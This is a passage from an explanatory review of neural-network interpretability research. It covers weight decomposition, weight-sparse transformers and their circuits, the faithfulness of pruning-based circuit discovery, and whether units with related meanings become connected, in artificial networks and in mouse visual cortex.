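VPD also covers how the model computes where to attend, which attribution graphs leave fixed. The query and key matrices determine this, and most of their subcomponents are spread over several attention heads. One query-key pair makes several heads attend to recent tokens, and removing its query subcomponent sharply reduced that attention.

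### Editing, comparisons and limits

If a subcomponent is one mechanism, a person should be able to rewrite it and predict the result. Bushnaq and colleagues picked a subcomponent that is active on the first character of emoticons, such as the colon in ":)", and inactive on colons elsewhere. They replaced its output direction with one that strongly favors the letter "o", so that the model would finish emoticons as surprised faces. The edit worked, with some side effects on other text.

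They compared the hand edit with LoRA, a standard method that trains a small addition to a weight matrix. LoRA trained on 947 examples did better than the hand edit and disturbed other text less, both near emoticons and elsewhere. With 10 examples, it did better only near emoticons. The researchers say they chose the task because a few subcomponents seemed to deal only with emoticons. The edit is good evidence that they had read this subcomponent correctly, but weak evidence that most behaviors could be edited this way.

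When the team replaced all four layers of neurons, VPD reproduced the model better than transcoders did for the same number of active parts. But they had trained VPD to match the model's final output and the transcoders, as is usual, to match each layer's output. With the same training goal, VPD's advantage disappeared, although VPD performed better when the training goal and the test differed.

A clearer advantage of VPD is that it finds a stable number of parts. Given anywhere from half to four times the original number of subcomponents, it always used about 6,500 to 7,000, while the transcoders used nearly every feature they were given. The number of parts in a VPD graph therefore seems to be a property of the network. The narrow "during" features suggest that this is not true of a transcoder graph.

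The decomposition is still far from exact. With only the necessary subcomponents, the model's loss rises from 2.71 to between 2.94 and 3.02, about what the original model's loss was after a tenth of its training. The adversary can also still damage the output. After 20 steps of searching, the difference between the damaged output and the original was 0.83, where 0 means identical, and after 320 steps it was 40.2. Bushnaq and colleagues don't know how well the decomposition should withstand such attacks, since a strong enough adversary can exploit random noise in parts that hardly matter.

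Some subcomponents are also polysemantic. The one that carries femaleness from "princess" is active on women's names, but apparently also in scientific text. The arrows in these graphs are attributions for one prompt. They show how strongly one part affected another but not the rule that connects them, and nobody could calculate the model's output from the graph alone. VPD has in effect turned pieces of the weights into the graph's nodes, but most of the arrows between them still have no fixed, readable value.

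### A cheaper factorization

VPD needs a great deal of training to split even a small model. *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (Yan, Huang and colleagues, August 2026) describes a method that takes less compute. It approximates a weight matrix W as the product of two matrices, A and B, in which most entries are zero. A row of new units sits between A and B. Each unit is a rank-one part of the matrix, like a VPD subcomponent, but it reads from only a few inputs through A and writes to only a few outputs through B.

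The method fits A and B to a small sample of the model's activity. When it replaced one matrix in GPT-2 Small and in several larger models, the largest with 27 billion parameters, it was as accurate as transcoders and a variant of VPD while using less than 1% of the data they needed. The original VPD never became accurate enough for this comparison, so the researchers trained the variant to match the output of the single matrix. Circuits built from the new units also needed fewer connections to reproduce the model's behavior on tasks such as choosing the right pronoun.

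It is partly expected that a method that sets most connections to zero would need fewer of them. Yan and colleagues tested whether factoring the matrix alone would work as well. Two exact factorizations with dense factors needed more connections to achieve the same results, so the sparsity contributes to the reduction.

They also replaced all 48 attention and neuron matrices of GPT-2 Small at once. The small errors added up, giving a loss of 3.90. Retraining the nonzero entries while leaving the zeros in place lowered the loss to 3.44. A model trained from scratch with equally few weights reached 3.45, using about 140 times as much text. Because the retraining aimed to predict text rather than stay close to the original weights, the improved version may no longer compute things the way GPT-2 does.

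Even when a circuit has few connections, they may be hard to interpret. In a circuit for comparing numbers, the researchers examined six of the highest-ranked units and found that four responded to numbers, quantities or measurements, while the other two responded to syntax or names. They based these labels on the 20 passages that activated each unit most strongly, and neurons also look most interpretable on such passages. They found that many units interact when their outputs pass through the same neurons, and they caution against treating each unit as independent or as having a single meaning.

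## The case for training networks to have few connections

Yan and colleagues started from a trained network and looked for a version of its weights that was mostly zeros. A designer can instead force most weights to be zero during training, so the network has to learn with few connections. The designer sets the maximum number of connections but doesn't choose what they mean, and training determines which ones remain.

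Training a network to have few connections should discourage superposition. In an ordinary transformer, a neuron can read every dimension of the residual stream, so the network loses nothing by spreading a concept over hundreds of them. A neuron that can read only a few dimensions can't read a concept stored that way. Training should then favor storing each concept in one or a few places, where a person has a chance of finding it.

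### Keeping only the largest weights

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained small transformers with few connections on Python code. After every training step, they kept the weights with the largest absolute values in each matrix and set the others to zero.

Suppose a matrix has four weights, and after each training step all but the two largest in absolute value are set to zero. One step leaves the weights at 0.9, −0.5, 0.3 and 0.1, so the last two become zero. The next step changes the four by 0, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.6, which gives 0.9, −0.4, 0.1 and 0.6, so the second and third become zero. A connection that was set to zero can therefore return, as the fourth does here.

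Over the first half of training, the researchers gradually lowered the share of weights allowed to be nonzero, from all of them to about 1 in 1,000 in the sparsest models. They also allowed only about a quarter of the activations to be nonzero. They set no limit on one extra matrix, which links each token directly to each possible next token, so the other weights don't need to store which token usually follows which. This matrix is easy to interpret because each of its weights connects two tokens.

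A designer can widen a network while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed, so that each neuron has fewer connections. Gao and colleagues found that widening a model this way improved its predictions and made its circuits smaller. Cutting the number of nonzero weights without widening the model also made its circuits smaller, but it made the predictions worse.

### Twenty tasks and a pruning method

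To compare sparse and dense models, the researchers wrote 20 small tasks, each a choice between two ways to continue a piece of Python code. In one, the model has to close a string with a single or double quote to match the opening quote. In another, it has to track whether a variable holds a set or a string. In a third, it has to choose whether a line ends with a colon, as after "while True", or without one, as after "return True".

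For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit that could still do it. A node in these circuits is a neuron, one of the numbers an attention head computes for a token, or a place where a layer reads or writes a single dimension of the residual stream. An edge is a nonzero weight between two nodes. For example, a neuron that reads from one dimension and writes to another forms a circuit with three nodes and two edges.

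The pruning method scores every node, keeps those with positive scores, and fixes the rest at their average activation over the training text. An optimization procedure adjusts the scores to reduce both the task error and the number of nodes kept, without changing the model's weights. The usual target was a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to giving the right continuation a probability of about 86%.

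Gao and colleagues compared a sparse model with a dense one that predicted ordinary code equally well. Averaged over the tasks, the sparse model's circuits had about one-sixteenth as many edges as the dense model's at every target loss. Removing a circuit's nodes while leaving the rest of the network intact severely damaged performance on the task, so the circuits seemed to be necessary as well as sufficient.

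These results depend on the search method. Ranking nodes by their estimated contribution, roughly what Arora and colleagues did to find neuron circuits in Llama, gave much larger circuits than optimizing the scores. But an optimized search is also more likely to find circuits that reach the target in a way the model doesn't.

### How the model closes a string

The best-known of these circuits handles the quotes. It has 12 nodes and 9 edges, and the researchers could draw all of it.

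The opening token is a parenthesis followed by either a double or a single quote. Each version affects its own dimension of the residual stream, and two neurons in the first layer read these dimensions. One neuron is active for either kind of quote, so it detects a quote. The other is positive for a double quote and negative for a single one, so its sign indicates the type. For example, suppose each token sets its dimension to 1, the first neuron adds the two dimensions, and the second subtracts the single-quote dimension from the double-quote dimension. A double quote then gives 1 and 1, and a single quote gives 1 and −1.

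Much later in the network, an attention head copies the quote type to the end of the string. A head computes a query for the current token and a key for every token so far, and it attends most to the tokens whose keys match the query. It then copies a number called the value from those tokens. In this circuit, the key comes from the neuron that detects quotes and the value comes from the neuron that records their type. The query is nearly constant, so at the last token the head always attends most to a quote.

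Suppose there are four tokens, and the match is 5 for the opening quote and 0 for each of the other three. The head raises *e* to the power of each match and divides by the total, so the quote gets 148 / (148 + 3), or about 98%, of the attention. The head therefore writes about 0.98 into the stream if the opening quote is double and about −0.98 if it is single. The final weights turn a positive number into a double quote and a negative number into a single one.

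Every edge here joins units with related meanings and also makes sense as a step of computation, although nobody specified it by hand. The edges are the model's real weights, which stay the same for every input, unlike the arrows in an attribution graph or in Bushnaq and colleagues' princess graph.

The neurons and attention channels in this circuit are also used for things other than closing strings. They have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the circuit accounts for 9 of them. Across all the training text, the researchers found that some of the nodes had exactly the meaning they had in the task and others did not. OpenAI's plain-language account, *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025), acknowledges that large parts of these models' computation remain uninterpreted.

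### Predicting mistakes from the wiring

A harder task is deciding whether to close a list with one bracket or two. The circuit that Gao and colleagues found does this crudely. One attention head averages an "open bracket" signal over all the tokens so far, and a second checks whether the average is high enough to indicate a nested list.

Someone who understands this can predict when the model will fail. Suppose the threshold is 0.15. A flat list with one open bracket in ten tokens gives an average of 0.1, so the model closes one bracket. A nested list with two in ten gives 0.2, so it closes two. But a nested list with two in 20 also gives 0.1, so the model should wrongly close only one. An unmatched open bracket in a comment before a flat list should make it wrongly close two.

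Both predictions were correct. The unpruned model failed on long nested lists, and a misleading comment made it close two brackets when it should have closed one. Dense models of similar ability also failed on the long lists. The unpruned model's failures are better evidence for the explanation than the size of the circuit, because they show that the explanation holds for the whole model on inputs the researchers had not used to find it.

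This circuit was harder to extract, though. The researchers removed some redundant parts by hand and rescaled others to compensate. The parts they kept have 283 connections to the rest of the network, and the parts they left out have another 1,217. They also say they chose to interpret circuits that looked simple, and each took about a day of one researcher's time.

Researchers could describe the main route through the circuit that tracks a variable's type, but not everything around it. In that route, one attention head copies the variable's name to the place where the code assigns its value. When the variable appears again, another head uses the name to find that place and copies the type from it.

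### The price of sparse weights

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times more computation to train and run than dense models of similar ability. This is partly because graphics chips are fast at multiplying solid blocks of numbers, and weights scattered among zeros don't form such blocks. According to Gao and colleagues, the H100, a widely used chip, can do about 989 trillion operations per second in the units built for multiplying blocks and about 60 trillion in its other units. They think that improvements would help but that weight-sparse models can never match the efficiency of dense ones.

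They also struggled to keep the models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. Even in the models they trained, the circuits for harder tasks spread some concepts over several nodes that also do other things. They accept that capable models may perform complex tasks in ways that have no simple description, which is close to Hendrycks and Hiscott's objection from complex systems.

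For these reasons they don't expect anyone to build a leading model this way. One hope is to train sparse models about as capable as GPT-3 and use their circuits as a guide to what to look for in dense models. This would work only if sparse and dense models solve problems in similar ways. The shared failure on long lists is some evidence that they do.

### Bridges to an existing model

Another approach is to train a sparse model as a readable counterpart to an existing dense one. Gao and colleagues connect the two with "bridges". Before each layer, one half of a bridge translates the dense model's activations into the sparse model's, and the other half does the reverse.

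The sparse model and the bridges are trained together so that one model can begin processing a text and the other can finish. For example, the dense model might run the first two layers, after which a bridge converts its activations and the sparse model runs the remaining layers. The output should still match the dense model's. This discourages the sparse model from computing the same answers in a completely different way, because its activations have to work as a replacement for the dense model's at every layer.

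The researchers then tried to control the dense model by changing the sparse one. In a sparse partner of a four-layer model, they found a dimension that records whether a quote is single or double. They gave both models a string that opened with a double quote, changed this dimension to the value it has after a single quote, and sent the change across the bridge. The dense model became much more likely to close the string with a single quote. A similar change to a dimension that marks lines starting with "while", "if" or "except" made the dense model more likely to end a line with a colon, but the effect was weaker.

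These results show that the sparse model's dimensions correspond to something the dense model uses, but not that the connections correspond. The researchers changed activations at one point and did not test whether each edge of the sparse circuit has a counterpart in the dense model. The experiments are also preliminary and cover two tasks.

### Describing one weight at a time

The circuits explain a few weights on a few tasks. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) asked whether a randomly chosen weight has a short description that holds on ordinary text. This is a more direct test of whether a person can read the weight graph.

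Researchers set one weight to zero, ran the model on a large body of text and recorded where its predictions changed. A language model then wrote up to 100 candidate descriptions of what the places with the largest changes had in common. Each description was a small program that returns yes or no for every token, for example by checking whether the token is "import" or "from".

They scored a description by putting the weight back in some places and leaving it out everywhere else:

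recovery = share of the damage repaired by restoring the weight only where the description says yes

inverse = share of the damage repaired by restoring it only where the description says no

Suppose removing a weight raises the model's loss by 100 units. If restoring the weight only where its description applies leaves the loss 10 units too high, recovery is 0.9. If restoring it only where the description does not apply leaves the loss 80 units too high, the inverse is 0.2. The score is the smaller of recovery and 1 − inverse, which here is 0.8. A weight counted as interpretable if its best description scored at least 0.75.

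A description that outputs yes at every token would get a perfect score, so the researchers rejected any that output yes at more than half of the tokens. This limit also keeps random guessing from scoring well, since a program that outputs yes at random 40% of the time would repair about 40% of the damage and score about 0.4.

A description can also happen to fit the text it came from, so the researchers rescored each description on ten separate stretches of new text. They counted a weight as robustly interpretable only if its average score was reliably high.

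| Model | Passed on one new stretch of text | Robustly interpretable across ten |
|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' sparse model, Python code | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori's sparse model, simple stories | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense model, simple stories | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, a standard dense model | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The percentages are shares of the nonzero weights that the researchers sampled from the layers of neurons. Drori's two models are the fairest comparison because they have the same architecture and learned from the same stories. The stricter test increased the ratio between their percentages from about 2 to 1 to about 6 to 1. Much of what had looked interpretable in the dense models depended on which text the researchers happened to use.

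The choice of language model changed the rates by up to 30 percentage points, and stronger language models found more descriptions, but the ranking of the four models never changed. Weights with a large effect on the loss were also easier to describe. In the sparse models, about a quarter of these weights passed the robust test.

One neuron in Gao and colleagues' model responds to numbers and has only nine nonzero input weights. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim found that several of these weights matter for different kinds of number, such as those with one, two or three digits. In Drori's sparse model, a neuron that responds to verbs of speaking has positive weights that matter at words like "said" and "whispered", and negative ones that matter at "thought" and "believed". Each neuron's activation combines the effects of its weights, so nobody could separate those effects by looking at the activation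 alone.

The test can both overstate and understate how well the weights are understood. The descriptions cover when a weight matters but not what it computes, so a weight can pass without anyone understanding its part in a circuit. They could also refer only to nearby tokens, so some weights may have failed because the right description was impossible to write. For example, the current token alone doesn't show whether a quote opens or closes a string, and one weight in the string-closing circuit scored −0.98 when descriptions could mention only that token but 0.83 when they could also mention the eight tokens before it.

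Even so, the robust test left 85% of the nonzero weights in the best model without a description, although the model was trained to be readable.

### Circuits in networks that have learned nothing

Gao and colleagues' pruning method searches for a set of nodes that does the task. Such searches may be unreliable, because earlier research on image classifiers showed that they can succeed on networks that have learned nothing.

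Zhou, Lan and colleagues (2019), in *Deconstructing Lottery Tickets*, took networks with random weights and chose which weights to keep, without training them. These networks correctly classified 86% of handwritten digits and 41% of the small photographs in the CIFAR-10 data set. Guessing would give about 10% on either. Ramanujan, Wortsman and colleagues (2019), in *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?*, used a better search method and harder pictures. They found a part of a large network with random weights that matched the accuracy of a smaller network trained in the ordinary way.

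Their explanation is that a large network contains an enormous number of smaller ones. Let *q* be the tiny probability that one of these happens to have weights good enough for the task, and *S* the number of them. The probability that none is good enough is then roughly

(1 − q)^S

If the probability *q* that a subnetwork is good is one in a million and there are ten million to choose from, the chance that none is good is about 0.00005, so a good one almost certainly exists. Accuracy was best when the search kept between 30% and 70% of the weights, the range with the most possible subnetworks.

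The effect also appears in translation. Shen, Yao and colleagues (2021), in *What's Hidden in a One-layer Randomly Weighted Transformer?*, found working translation systems inside a transformer with random weights. With trained word representations and random weights elsewhere, the best system reached 98% of a trained transformer's score on one set of translations and 92% on another.

These searches chose among individual weights, which gives them far more freedom than choosing among nodes. Gao and colleagues' method resembles one developed in *Low-Complexity Probing via Finding Subnetworks* (Cao, Sanh and Rush, 2021). That paper compared the method's results on a trained language model, BERT, with its results on the same model after resetting the weights to random numbers. In the main tests, the search chose which neurons to keep. On working out the grammatical structure of sentences, it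 scored about 87 out of 100 with the trained model and 40 with the fully random one. On tagging words as nouns, verbs and so on, it scored 93 and 72.

A search over neurons therefore reflects what a model has learned, but it still partly succeeds when the model has learned nothing. The strength of the evidence from a successful search depends on how well the same search would do on a random network, which varies by task.

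### Small circuits that misdescribe the model

Drori (2026), working in the Anthropic Fellows Program, trained sparse and dense models on simple stories and checked the circuits much more closely. The tasks were choosing "he" or "she" to match a name, choosing "him" or "her" in sentences with two names, and deciding whether a sentence ends in a question mark.

The main result held up. The sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense one on both pronoun tasks, but on the question task only two of them did, and by a smaller margin. Drori counted nodes, whereas Gao and colleagues had counted edges. This answers one possible objection to the original comparison, that a sparse network has fewer edges between any given set of nodes. If ten nodes feed ten others, a dense network has 100 edges between them and a sparse one may have 10, even if both need the same 20 nodes.

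The circuits looked interpretable too, but several tests suggested that they did not describe what the model really does.

The most striking test used a nonsense task. In the real pronoun task, the model should continue an opening such as "when Leo went home," with "he". Drori instead used the pruning method to look for a circuit that predicts "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. Nothing in a model's training on stories would teach it this rule, yet the method found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was right more than 95% of the time. The real task needed only about 10 nodes for similar results, but 30 is still few enough that someone who saw only the circuit's size and accuracy might have believed the model had learned the rule.

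The number of possible circuits helps to explain this, since there are more than 10^87 ways to choose 30 nodes from 10,000. The model presumably also represents whether a name belongs to a man or a woman, so the search only had to find some route from that representation to the two words.

Pruning also changed how parts of the model worked. In one pronoun circuit, the original model uses an attention head that attends from the last token to the name. The pruned version has no nodes for the query or the key, so the head attends equally to every token. It still gives the right answer because the values it copies are large only at names. Someone who studied the pruned circuit would conclude that the model doesn't need to locate the name, although the head does locate it in the full model.

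Some nodes changed their meaning after pruning. One was positive for men's names in the original model and negative for women's names in the pruned one. Another separated questions from other sentences in the pruned model but not in the original.

The last test was whether the circuits behave like the model on new sentences. For example, "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged" should continue with "him", meaning Leo. Drori ran the search only on sentences in which the two names had different genders. A circuit can get all of these right by matching the pronoun to the first name's gender, or by choosing the opposite of the second name's gender. The second rule gives the wrong pronoun when both names have the same gender. The full model was right on 89% of the sentences with different genders and 81% of those with the same gender, so it can't have been relying on the second rule.

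Drori ran the search 100 times from different random starting points, and 77 of the circuits reached the target loss. Many of them were wrong on nearly every sentence with two names of the same gender, as if they had used the second rule. So the same method applied to the same model could produce circuits that give opposite predictions, depending on the random start.

### Why removing nodes can flatter a circuit

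Small circuits do so well partly because a rescaling step before each layer brings the stream to a standard size. Suppose ten nodes each push the answer in the right direction by 1, and the stream has a size of 20. After rescaling, the total push is 10 / 20 = 0.5. If pruning leaves only one of these nodes and shrinks the stream to a size of 2, the push is still 1 / 2 = 0.5, so one node seems to have the same effect as all ten.

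Drori prevented this by keeping the scale from the original model, and the circuits then had to be much larger to reach the same loss. On the task with two names, the larger model's circuits generalized better with this change, but the smaller model's generalized worse, so the rescaling is not the only problem.

The way Drori removed nodes may also matter. Drori set them to zero because this gave smaller circuits, whereas Gao and colleagues replaced each node with its average. Drori later thought that averages might have been more faithful, although they led to circuits of about 100 nodes for a task as simple as matching a pronoun to a name. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that replacing nodes with their averages is not a complete test. A stricter test would replace each supposedly irrelevant node with any of the values it takes on ordinary text, and they found this much harder to pass.

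Yan and colleagues found independent evidence of a problem when they trained a sparse version of GPT-2 Small to compare with their own method. On two of their four tasks, the circuit they found in the sparse model could do the task, but removing it from the model had almost no effect or even improved the result. Their sparse model kept about a third of its weights, far more than Gao and colleagues' sparsest models, so this result may be weak evidence about networks that keep 1 weight in 1,000.

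Drori concludes that the tests show the pruning method is flawed but are weak evidence about whether sparse training itself is promising. This seems right, since some of the best evidence for sparse training doesn't depend on pruning. The bracket mistakes happened in the complete model, and Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim removed one weight at a time and left the others in place. The 16-fold reduction does depend on pruning, because it measures what the pruning method finds.

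### Testing circuits harder

The warning that errors can cancel in neuron circuits came from a researcher commenting on Drori's work. The researcher thinks the proposed remedy, removing random or adversarially chosen sets of nodes outside the circuit, would also make it unnecessary to hold the rescaling fixed. The researcher's team makes the adversary choose the same removals for a whole batch of examples so that it can't exploit random noise.

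Drori hopes someone will find a good measure of faithfulness, change the pruning method to satisfy it, and then check whether sparse models still have smaller circuits. *Sparse but Not Simpler* (Zhang, 2026) did something similar for image classifiers. Zhang removed 70% or 90% of a trained transformer's weights and retrained the rest to recover some of the lost accuracy. Zhang then used three safeguards when searching for circuits. The search rewarded circuits for matching the model's own decisions instead of the correct labels, limited the effect of rescaling, and compared circuits only at the same level of agreement with their models.

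With these safeguards, the circuits in the pruned models were no smaller than those in the dense one. In the dense model, a circuit for recognizing one class of object contained 15.0% of the nodes on average, and the circuits in the main set of pruned models were larger by 0.57 to 0.84 percentage points. Counted in weights, the pruned circuits were about 3 and 9 times smaller, but only because pruning had removed weights everywhere.

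Zhang also showed that a careful search does find weights that matter for a given class. After removing 70% of the weights without retraining, Zhang restored some of those in the dense model's circuit for that class. This repaired most of the damage to that class, far more than restoring the same number of weights elsewhere.

These models learned with dense weights and then kept only 10% to 30% of them, whereas Gao and colleagues' models had to learn with 0.1%. The result therefore doesn't contradict Gao and colleagues' findings, but it means that a network with few connections need not have simple circuits, and that counting edges can make its circuits look simpler than they are.

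## Do units with related meanings end up connected?

Every edge in the string-closing circuit joins units with related meanings, but Gao and colleagues chose to interpret circuits that looked simple. To find out whether training tends to connect related units, researchers have to measure similarity in meaning and connection strength for many pairs of units and check whether one predicts the other.

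### Similar activity without a connection

Two units can respond alike without being connected. Suppose units D and E are in the same layer, and each has a weight of 2 from a fur detector and 1 from a tail detector. They have the same activation on every image, but they aren't connected, because units in the same layer of an ordinary network don't feed into one another.

Ostojic and Fusi describe a network with two tables, each with a row for every neuron. A neuron's row in the first table lists its response in each situation, and its row in the second lists the weights it receives and sends. Neurons D and E have identical rows in the first table and similar rows in the second. Neurons with similar weights connect to the same things, but not necessarily to each other.

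### Animals before canaries

*A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2018) gives the best account of how related things come to have similar activity. Its network has an input unit for each item, a hidden layer, and an output unit for each property. There is no ReLU, so each unit outputs its total. The table below extends one of the paper's examples.

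| | Canary | Salmon | Oak | Rose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grows | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Moves | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Has roots | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Flies | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Swims | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Has bark | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Has petals | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Singular value decomposition splits such a table into modes. Each mode pairs a pattern across the items with a pattern across the properties, and its singular value measures its strength. The first mode treats all four items alike and has a strength of 2.65. The second separates animals from plants, with a strength of 1.73. The third separates canary from salmon and the fourth separates oak from rose, each with a strength of 1. The animal–plant mode is stronger than the last two because it involves all four items and accounts for both moving and having roots.

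Saxe and colleagues proved that a network with small starting weights learns each mode separately, in a time of about

time = (τ / s) × ln(s / ε)

where *s* is the mode's strength, *ε* is its tiny strength at the start, and *τ* depends on the learning rate. If *ε* is 0.001, the four modes take 3.0, 4.3, 6.9 and 6.9 units of time. The network therefore separates animals from plants before it separates canary from salmon. Without the hidden layer, it would learn all the modes at about the same time. The hidden layer makes the difference because each set of weights changes in proportion to the other, so a mode grows slowly from near zero and then quickly, and a strong mode reaches the quick phase sooner.

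Learning in this order produces temporary mistakes. These are the network's outputs for "flies" as it adds each mode:

| Modes learned | Canary | Salmon | Oak | Rose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| First two | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| All | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

For a while during training, the network partly predicts that salmon can fly, because it has learned that salmon are animals but not yet how they differ from canaries. Saxe and colleagues compare this error to children's belief that worms have bones.

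A category also has to stand out enough in the data for the network to learn it, even if it seems sensible to a person. Suppose the members of a category have each of its typical features 60% of the time, and other items have them 20% of the time. With 1,000 items and 1,600 features in total, the theory predicts that the network can learn a category of 40 items that share 40 typical features, but not one of 30 items that share 30.

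After training, items with related meanings have similar patterns in the hidden layer. On a scale where 1 means two patterns point the same way, canary and salmon score 0.37, and canary and oak score 0.14. The canary and salmon units still aren't connected to each other. They are related only through their weights into the hidden layer, and the theory doesn't determine those weights individually.

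In one solution, a hidden unit separates animals from plants and another separates canary from salmon. The weights from canary to these units are 0.66 and 0.71, and the weights from salmon are 0.66 and −0.71. Rotating the two units by 45 degrees, and adjusting the outgoing weights to match, changes canary's weights to 0.97 and −0.03 and salmon's to −0.03 and 0.97. The units now look like a canary detector and a salmon detector, but the network's outputs haven't changed. In this theory, meaning determines which items have similar patterns but not what any one hidden unit or weight stands for.

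### Networks whose units feed each other

This question, taken literally, is easiest to test in a recurrent network. The units feed one another over several time steps, so every pair can have a weight in each direction.

Cueva, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Emergence of Functional and Structural Properties of the Head Direction System*, trained a recurrent network of 100 units to track which way an animal is facing. The network received the starting direction, and then only how fast and which way the animal was turning at each of 500 time steps. All its connections started out random.

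Two classes of unit emerged. Compass units respond to a particular heading, whether or not the animal is turning. Shifter units respond to a heading combined with a direction of turning. A Compass unit that prefers east excites other Compass units that prefer roughly east and inhibits those that prefer west, which keeps a patch of neighboring units active after the starting signal ends. Similarity of tuning (what a unit responds to) therefore predicts the sign and strength of the connections among Compass units.

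The Shifters follow a different rule. A clockwise Shifter that prefers east excites Compass units that prefer headings slightly south of east and inhibits those that prefer headings slightly north of it. These connections can move the patch of activity around the compass only because they join units with different preferred headings.

Cueva and colleagues checked these roles by cutting connections. Without the connections from the Compass units, the patch of activity disappeared and the network could no longer output its heading. Cutting the connections from the clockwise Shifters made a stationary network drift counterclockwise, as if the two sets normally cancel each other out. The network could still hold a heading when both sets were cut off.

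Similarity between units can also change while the weights stay the same. *Recurrent neural network models for working memory of continuous variables* (2021) describes a network of 100 recurrent units that has to remember the angles of two lines. While it remembered only the first line, the average weight from an input unit to a recurrent unit depended on how close their preferred angles for that line were. By the time it was remembering both, many units had changed their tuning, and the average weight depended on their preferred angles for the second line instead. Whether related units seem to be connected could therefore depend on when a researcher measures their preferences.

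### The wiring of a mouse's visual cortex

In biology, the like-to-like rule is the idea that similar neurons connect to each other. The largest test of it used MICrONS, a data set from the visual cortex of one mouse. Researchers recorded the activity of about 75,000 neurons while the mouse watched videos, then imaged the same tissue with an electron microscope. According to *Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex*, the reconstruction contains more than 200,000 cells and half a billion synapses, the contacts through which one neuron affects another.

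In *Functional connectomics reveals general wiring rule in mouse visual cortex*, Ding, Fahey and colleagues (2025) analyzed 148 sending neurons, whose branches people had checked by hand, and 4,811 neurons that receive signals from them. To measure similarity, they trained an artificial network to predict each neuron's responses, ran it on 250 new ten-second videos, and calculated how closely the predicted responses of two neurons rose and fell together. The main results were the same with responses recorded from the mouse.

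Neurons with similar responses might connect only because they are close together. To test this, the researchers compared each sending neuron with three groups: neurons it connects to, neurons that come within five thousandths of a millimeter of its outgoing branch without connecting, and neurons in the same region that never come that close. The first group was the most similar to the sending neuron and the third was the least. Outgoing branches therefore tend to grow near similar neurons, and they tend to form synapses with the more similar of the neurons they pass.

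Branches tend to grow near neurons that respond to similar features and near neurons that respond to the same part of the visual field. Once a branch is close to a neuron, only similarity of features makes a synapse between them more likely. Neurons that receive signals from the same sender also resemble one another more than their individual similarity to the sender would predict.

These effects are statistically clear but small. Ding and colleagues report a correlation of 0.032 between similarity and synapse size, which indicates a synapse's strength, but their significance value for the same 6,608 pairs implies a correlation closer to 0.12. Either way, similarity accounts for less than 2% of the variation in synapse size, too little to reconstruct the wiring from the neurons' meanings. The real effect may be somewhat larger, because many branches are incomplete and some neurons counted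 as unconnected may be connected. The wiring data also come from one mouse and cover only neurons that excite others.

### The same rule in a trained network

Ding and colleagues then looked for the rule in a recurrent network of 1,000 units that they had trained to recognize handwritten digits. Nothing in the training favored connections between similar units. They counted two units as connected if the weight between them was above 0.01, as about 35% of the weights were.

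Units with similar responses were more likely to be connected after training than before, and the effect was about as large as in the mouse. Units that received input from the same unit were again more alike than the pairwise rule predicts. The results were similar for pictures of clothing and for networks of different sizes.

Removing connections between similar units reduced accuracy more than removing random connections of the same strength, so the like-to-like connections contribute to accuracy. Ding and colleagues think these connections push the network toward similar states for similar inputs. For example, if different handwritten 3s activate overlapping groups of units that excite one another, an untidy 3 will end up producing much the same activity as a neat one.

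The correlation doesn't show that similarity causes connection, because a connection can itself make units more similar. If one unit excites another, their activations tend to rise together. Ding and colleagues expect like-to-like wiring wherever connections have this effect and training rewards similar responses to similar inputs. Their definition of a connection also leaves out negative weights, which made up half of the pattern among the Compass units.

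*Harnessing cortical geometry, wiring, and function as inductive biases* (2026) builds recurrent networks from the MICrONS data. Because the designers supply the structure, these networks can't show whether training would have produced it.

### From one layer to the next

In a network that is a plain stack of layers, a unit can connect to similar units only in the layers directly before and after its own. The curve detectors of InceptionV1 fit the like-to-like rule across layers, but they are a selected example and may not be typical.

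*Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment* (2026) reports a controlled comparison of two small convolutional networks that recognize handwritten digits. One was trained with an extra penalty that pushed its hidden neurons to specialize in particular digits. In that network, neurons that specialized in the same digit connected preferentially to each other, and this preference was significantly stronger than in the network without the penalty.

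Both networks were equally accurate, and their activity patterns were indistinguishable under two standard comparison methods. A network can therefore represent the digits in much the same way with or without strong like-to-like wiring. The wiring became more like-to-like when training forced single neurons to have clear meanings, which ordinary training doesn't do. The comparison covers one small network and one easy task.

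### Related words that share space

Superposition offers another way for related things to become linked. Elhage and colleagues' toy models used features that occurred mostly at random, so overlap between two features was usually noise for the network to filter out. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, trained the same kind of model on real text. Each input recorded which of 10,000 common words appeared in a passage. For any one word, the model computes:

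output for a word = ReLU(own strength × word + overlaps × other words + bias)

where each word is 1 if it is present and 0 if not, and the overlap of two words is the product of their directions.

Suppose "Christmas" has an own strength of 0.5, an overlap of 0.4 with "December" and a bias of −0.3. If only "Christmas" is present, the output is 0.2. If both words are present, it is 0.6, closer to the correct value of 1. If only "December" is present, it is 0.1, a small false alarm. The overlap helps because the two words often appear in the same passage.

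The trained network used this method widely. Words with related meanings formed clusters, and the months formed a circle, because January appears more often with December and February than with August. The network could barely recover "Beatles" when it was the only word present, but the other words improved its recovery in 81% of the test passages that contained it.

The clusters were clear when the network had 200 dimensions and weaker when it had 800, although weight decay restored them. In a smaller test with 12 features arranged in a cycle, the network reproduced the circle when it had fewer than six dimensions. With six to ten, it placed features in opposite pairs, and with 12 it gave each feature its own direction. Co-occurring words are therefore close together when limited dimensions or weight decay constrain the network, and the relation can disappear from the weights without those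 constraints.

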